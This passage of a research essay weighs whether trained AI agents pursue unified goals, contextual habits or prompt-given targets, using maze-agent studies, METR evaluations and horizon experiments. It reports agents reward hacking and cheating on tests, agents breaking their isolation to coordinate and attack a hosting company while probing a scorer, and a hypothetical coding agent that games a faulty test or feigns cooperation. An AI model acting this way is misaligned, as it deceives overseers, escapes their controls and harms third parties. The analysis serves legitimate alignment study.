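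Wang and colleagues don't report whether reinforcement learning makes these failures more or less common. A direct test would be to take one model at several stages of this training, give it the same instructions and constraints each time, and record how many steps it takes before first ignoring one. The results could show whether training keeps the model following everything the user asked for or only the parts that affect the score.

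### Persistence aimed at the score

In other cases, agents have very effectively pursued a target that people didn't intend. METR checks for this whenever it measures a time horizon. It runs an agent six times on each task and then looks for reward hacks, in which the agent gets a good score without doing the task the way the task's designers meant. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers decide whether to change the score.

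That decision can change the success rate substantially. If an agent passes a task in four of six runs but cheats in two of those four, its success rate is 67% if the cheating runs count as passes and 33% if they don't. In its June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR reported cheating and did not regard the time horizons it calculated for the model as robust. An agent that keeps looking for a way to pass until it finds one is persistent in Soares's sense, whether or not it cheats. Cheating shows only that the agent was aiming more at the score than at the task.

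It is harder to say where that target came from. The prompt describes the task, a program calculates the score, and similar programs determined which of the agent's actions were reinforced earlier in training. On most tasks, the same behaviour follows the prompt and scores well. When the two conflict, an agent that follows the score may have a lasting desire for reward, as Christiano worries, or it may have learned a narrower habit of making checks pass, which becomes active when it notices a check. That habit would be a heuristic, though one that can use all of the agent's planning skill. Cheating on many different tests is compatible with both explanations, because every test contains the cue that would trigger the habit.

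A much larger incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their cybersecurity skills. METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning, and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack.

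This is striking evidence of persistence, because the agents kept working together despite being isolated to prevent it. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The prompt gave them a cybersecurity task, which may explain the skills they used but doesn't explain their interest in the scorer. That interest is consistent with a target that came from the scoring itself or from earlier training on scored tasks.

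The agents may also have picked up their aim from the messages. An agent that reads a plan on a shared board can adopt the plan's target, just as it would adopt one from a user's prompt. A few agents with an unusual aim could then have recruited hundreds that started without it. This would be alarming for anyone running large groups of agents, but it would mean that most of the agents were retargetable. To check, researchers could look at what each agent was doing before it first read the board. If most were already investigating the scorer on their own, training is the more likely source.

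About 500 agents did not join the attack. If researchers treated each agent as a separate attempt at the same task and counted joining as the error, they would calculate an error-incoherence of about 42%. That figure would not capture the cooperation among the other 700. The agents also influenced one another, so they weren't independent attempts.

In this one evaluation, the agents kept pursuing a target despite obstacles and across many separate copies of the software, but that doesn't show they would have pursued it in another kind of work. If OpenAI had asked the same agents to write a history of lighthouses, with no scorer to find, a lasting interest in scores might have led them to look for a scorer anyway, while a habit triggered by evaluations would have stayed inactive.

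Ordinary use is a better test of whether a target persists across contexts, because the model is working for a user, usually without a grader. In November 2026, Zvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* described OpenAI's latest model as extremely intelligent but bad at working out what its users wanted. He thought it was very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader would rate highly, and that it often went beyond the work people had given it. This is one commentator's impression, supported by other users' complaints but not by any measurements of his own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company still had work to do to make the new models nice to work with.

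If the impression is accurate, something from training has carried over into situations where it no longer earns reward, which the cheating on tests can't show. What carried over could still be a set of habits. If graders tended to reward thorough answers that included extra features, and training strengthened whatever computations produced them, the model would keep adding features even for a user who had asked for a one-line change. It wouldn't need any idea of a grader to do this. Shard theory would predict this kind of leftover influence.

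An experiment could help separate a habit from a lasting goal. Researchers could ask a model for a short, simple program and leave a document among its files saying that an automatic grader will score the result. The document would say that the grader prefers long programs in half of the runs, and programs without comments in the other half. A model with a habit of being thorough would write much the same program in both cases, while a model with the goal of scoring well would change its program to suit the grader, against the user's request. The second model should also do this for essays, travel plans and spreadsheets.

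## What can be carried over from Procgen agents to frontier agents

### Was the maze network too weak?

In the online discussion of the maze study, a critic argued that the network was too weak to support conclusions about smarter agents. The critic expected that as agents improved, "it finds the cheese" would describe them more simply and accurately than a collection of shards would. One of the researchers replied that the network was easily strong enough for its task. It reached the cheese in nearly every training maze, and so did a version that Langosco and colleagues had trained with a quarter as many channels in each layer.

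The critic also asked whether a larger network could learn a path-finding algorithm such as A*, which extends several partial routes and keeps returning to the most promising one. The researcher thought this was basically impossible without a very different architecture, because search is awkward to represent in a deep convolutional network. Mini and colleagues explain that each convolutional layer passes information only between neighbouring squares. The network lacks anything like a transformer's attention, which can connect distant parts of the input in one layer.

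The spare channels show that a lack of capacity didn't force the mouse to ignore the cheese. But if search is so hard for a convolutional network to implement, not finding it in one is very weak evidence about other kinds of network. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that training favours search, and that networks never search unless training favours it. If 95% of convolutional networks would lack search even when training favoured it, finding no search would raise the probability that training doesn't favour it to only 51%. If the architecture made search easy, so that only 30% of networks would lack it when training favoured it, the same finding would raise the probability to 77%.

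Mini and colleagues didn't test for search. The researcher may have been too pessimistic about convolutional networks, since one without memory showed preliminary signs of planning in Sokoban.

An agent can also solve mazes perfectly without searching. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a convolutional network that runs the same layers repeatedly. The network appears to block off dead ends gradually until only the path from start to goal remains. This method always works in a maze without loops. It isn't search under the definition in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, because the network never compares candidate routes. So even a mouse that always found the cheese might not be searching for routes.

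Another commenter blamed the simplicity of the task rather than the size of the network. They predicted that a slight change in training, such as sometimes putting the cheese in the bottom-right corner, would make the mouse nearly always go for the cheese. The researcher doubted that most small changes would be enough. Even a mouse trained with cheese anywhere in a 15-by-15 block, in mazes no larger than 25 by 25, sometimes went to the top-right corner instead.

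The critic also offered an even bet that DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains a world model along with the policy, would produce a mouse that got the cheese in over 90% of test mazes. The original mouse got it in 69%. The researcher would have been somewhat surprised by a result that high. Running the experiment would show whether the mouse's mixed goals depend on the training method, but it would show little about a unified objective, because fetching cheese is the mouse's only task.

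### How frontier agents differ from the mouse

Frontier agents differ from the mouse in at least six relevant ways. Each of the three positions implies something different about their effects:

| Frontier agents... | If long tasks favour a unified goal | If contextual shards keep scaling | If planning grows without lasting goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| can repeat a computation many times | Search becomes easier to learn | Shards get a better planner to share | The planner improves, whatever its target |
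| learn from human text first | Search has more strategies to draw on | Reward has more existing patterns to strengthen | The agent gets practice at taking up other people's aims |
| train on many tasks | One search procedure pays off, and perhaps one goal, such as reward | More shards form, and some are broader | Training rewards changing targets on instruction |
| work through longer episodes | Returning to the target matters more | Broad shards and habits of recovery grow stronger | Little changes if the scaffold keeps restating the target |
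| receive goals in a prompt | The agent may obey only while this serves its own goal | The prompt activates some shards and not others | The prompt supplies the only target the agent needs |
| write out their reasoning | The agent can notice and remove conflicts between its aims | One shard's conclusions can activate another | People can read and change the target |

The effect of human text is a main point of dispute in *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an online dialogue about an AI that can complete a six-month research project. One participant thinks the AI might learn to combine the tactics of human researchers in new ways without considering hacking into a server to get more computing power. It could know how to hack the server and still not use that knowledge when it plans.

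The other participant replies that researchers constantly have to notice what they lack and find a way to get it. An AI that had done this in thousands of contexts would probably do the same when it lacked computing power. This participant also claims that any genuinely new six-month project has more than ten parts that differ more from the training data than breaking into the server would. The first participant had no refutation. The argument is a good reason to expect planning to spread to new methods, which the mouse could not have shown. But an agent that steals computing power to finish one project could still pursue a completely different goal in the next.

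Longer episodes may have less effect than Soares's argument suggests. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) cites a study in which agents that received only one score per episode settled into repetitive, safe behaviour. Chen and colleagues report that training is moving towards assigning credit step by step as tasks get longer, so each training signal a frontier agent receives may cover much less than a whole task.

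Putting a goal in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it, either. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, trained agents in simulated environments on recorded behaviour. Each training goal was a state that the recording reached later. They varied how far ahead these goals lay, then tested all the agents on goals the same short distance away. Agents that learned by imitation did much worse if their training goals had been distant. Agents trained with reinforcement learning had a milder version of the problem.

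Zhou and colleagues explain this by how much a goal reveals about the next action. They measure this with I(A; G | S), the information that the goal G gives about the action A, given the current state S. Suppose the recordings show a robot putting away three blocks, in every possible order equally often. If the goal is the state after one block has been put away, it identifies which block to pick up first, which gives log₂3, or about 1.6 bits. If the goal is to have all three blocks put away, the robot can start with any of them, so the goal gives no information about the first choice.

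As training goals became more distant, the agents' actions depended less on the goal and more on the current state. Longer horizons can therefore make an agent harder to retarget without giving it a goal of its own. This is closer to shard theory than to Soares's view. The result may not carry over to language models, because a detailed prompt usually gives more information about the next step than a distant final state does.

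Written reasoning also complicates comparisons with the mouse. Mini and colleagues looked for the mouse's goals in a single pass through its network, but a frontier agent can spread a search over pages of text. One participant in the dialogue describes this search as a separate algorithm that runs on top of the language model and may generalise differently from it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models can complete longer tasks in one turn when they are allowed to compute more steps in sequence. It also found that models make more mistakes when their context contains their earlier mistakes, so an agent's notes can preserve a mistaken aim as well as the right one.

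### Five conclusions from the maze and CoinRun agents

**An agent's skills can survive while its target changes.** This finding carries over best to frontier agents, because it requires only that two targets lead to the same behaviour in training and that the agent can use its skills for either. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* shows how this might work inside the mouse. Many channels in the last convolutional layer amount to "go up" or "go right". They point towards the cheese when it is in its usual block, but often point to the corner when it is elsewhere. This does not depend on the task being simple, and frontier agents that cheat on tests also use real programming skill to cheat.

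We can't tell from these agents how often this will happen in other systems. Moving the coin in 2% of levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent, but Langosco and colleagues' maze agents relied on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

**Behaviour can follow several context-dependent targets.** This is true of any agent that follows prompts. Irrelevant details may also change an agent's target, as the straight-line distance to the cheese seemed to do for the mouse. But a mouse with fixed preferences could behave the same way if it used that distance as a quick estimate of how far it had to walk. A frontier agent could calculate the walking distance, so it might not show this quirk. The mouse's behaviour is therefore only weak evidence that frontier agents have such quirks, though it is a reason to test for them.

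**Simple features can predict which target an agent pursues.** In one maze, the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another it wouldn't go two squares out of its way for cheese further from the corner. The method of looking for predictive features carries over to frontier agents better than the features themselves, because nobody knows in advance what would correspond to distance from the corner in a long conversation about software.

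High accuracy can also mislead when the behaviour is rare. If an agent tampers with its tests in one job out of 1,000, a predictor that always predicts "no tampering" is right 99.9% of the time but misses every case of tampering.

**Internal edits can redirect an agent.** This has already carried over in part to language models. Early in the maze project, Turner estimated a 60% chance that adding or subtracting activations could quickly change a language model's values. He claimed credit for this prediction after Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had strengthened one pattern of activations.

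However, changing what a model talks about is easier than changing what it works towards for several hours. Even in the mouse, edits worked best when they directed it to places near its route to the top-right corner, and a cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was in or near the same place. A frontier agent might also return to its original goal after reading it in its notes.

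The absence of unified search in Procgen agents shouldn't be carried over to frontier agents at all. The Sokoban agent is just as small as the Procgen agents and learned to plan, and even an agent that plans may lack a unified objective.

### A coding agent and its tests

Suppose developers train a coding agent on thousands of jobs and reward it whenever its code passes the tests. In training, passing the tests and doing what the user wanted nearly always go together, just as the coin and the end of the level did. A shop then asks the agent to make delivery free on orders of £50 or more.

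If there are no tests, an agent made of heuristics would do whatever the familiar parts of the job triggered. It might write tests because it often did so in training, or stop too early because nothing was failing. An agent with a unified goal would most plausibly be after a high score, so it would look for signs of how someone will judge the code and work carefully only if it expected a careful check. A retargetable planner would work from the shop's request and check for itself what happens to orders of £49.99 and £50.

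Suppose there are tests, but one of them wrongly requires a delivery charge on a £50 order. In the bundle, a habit of fixing failed tests would conflict with a habit of following instructions, and moving the error message to the end of the output might be enough to change which habit wins. The score-seeker would make the test pass wherever the message appeared, if it expected the test to determine its score. The planner would make delivery free on £50 orders and report the faulty test. If the shop had told it only to make every test pass, it would do that instead.

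Halfway through, the shop decides to charge for delivery by weight. The bundle would probably switch, but it might leave the £50 rule in place because the old tests still check for it. A clearer message from the shop should make that less likely. The score-seeker would switch if it expected the new aim to count towards its score. Otherwise, it might keep working to pass the old tests while appearing to cooperate. The planner would drop free delivery and reuse what it had learned about the shop's code.

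No single result would be conclusive, since a score-seeker that expects a careful reviewer behaves just like the planner. Researchers could separate the explanations by repeating the job with the faulty test and changing, one at a time, where the error message appears, who will judge the result, and what the shop asks for. A pure bundle of heuristics should be unusually sensitive to the position of the message, a score-seeker to the judge, and a planner to the request.

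A real agent may respond to all three changes, so the size of each effect matters more than the label we give it. Suppose moving the message changed the agent's choice in 5% of jobs, changing the judge in 10%, and changing the request in 80%. It would then be fair to call the agent mostly retargetable.

### An experiment that varies only the horizon

These tests could show what an agent has learned, but not whether long tasks were the cause. To test that, researchers could train several copies of one language model on the same 6,400 programming jobs. One group would do each job as a separate episode, another in chains of ten, and another in chains of 100. Within a chain, each job would build on the agent's own earlier code, so its mistakes would cause problems in later jobs. The separate jobs would start from correct versions of the same code. Every prompt would state the same overall aim,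 and every completed job would earn one point.

The researchers would also have to separate the length of the task from the credit span. In half of the chains, each point would count only towards the job in which the agent earned it. In the other half, the agent would receive its total at the end, and training would credit that total to the whole chain. With chains of 100 jobs, agents in the second group would get 64 scores instead of 6,400, so they would probably learn more slowly. Researchers should therefore compare the groups both after the same amount of training and at the same level of skill.

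After training, every agent would do the same new jobs, with unexpected obstacles and some changes to the assigned aim. If Soares is right, agents trained on longer chains should recover from more obstacles. If long tasks also produce a unified goal, those agents should keep pursuing something from their training after the aim changes, even in unrelated work. If shard theory is right, they should persist most in jobs that resemble their training. On Christiano's view, they could persist more in every kind of job while a new prompt still redirected all the groups equally quickly.

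Dang, Just and Jia (2026) ran a fairly similar experiment with imitation in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to copy a stronger model's work at a computer's command line. They used the same recordings for every version, but cut them off after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens (pieces of text). They then gave each version eight attempts at every task in a test set.

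| Length of recording used | Tasks solved at least once | Successful attempts | Successes after recovering from a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 24 | 78 | 61 |
| 8,000 tokens | 25 | 97 | 72 |
| 12,000 tokens | 29 | 111 | 82 |
| 16,000 tokens | 26 | 110 | 83 |

Dang and colleagues conclude that short recordings make agents give up too early, while the longest make them persist too long. Successful attempts took 12.7 rounds of action on average after training on the longest recordings, compared with 10.8 after training on 12,000 tokens. Longer recordings led to more recoveries, but also to more successes of every kind. The share of successes that involved a recovery was 78% with the shortest recordings and 75% with the longest, so training on longer recordings doesn't seem to have improved recovery in particular.

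The comparison also doesn't hold the amount of data fixed, because longer recordings contain more text. But more text didn't always help. A model trained first on short recordings and then on a selected half of the longer continuations succeeded in 122 attempts, compared with 110 for a model trained on everything.

*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) comes closer in its training method. It used reinforcement learning to train web-browsing agents that could take at most 5, 10 or 20 steps. Agents with the longer limits learned more slowly and acted more randomly, though they did better on websites that required a lot of exploration. The experiment varied how many steps the agents could take, not how many dependent steps the task needed.

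Other studies offer useful parts of a design. *UltraHorizon* (2025) varies task length within one environment by giving agents one to five hidden rules to discover, and scores fall sharply as the number of rules rises. However, it varies the length only in testing, and adding rules also gives agents more to work out. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained simulated four-legged robots to reach goals up to 10 metres away and tested them on more distant ones. Some of the skill carried over, but no method generalised perfectly. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) trained agents on the same tasks and actions with two different descriptions of the current situation, then tested them on both. A similar test would help show whether an agent's persistence depends on a familiar format.

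These experiments mostly measured success and persistence. Zhou and colleagues also measured how strongly the agents' actions depended on the goal, so their work is the most relevant to changes of aim. If language models behave like those agents, the ones trained on the longest chains would be the slowest to adopt the shop's new aim and would rely on habit in the meantime.
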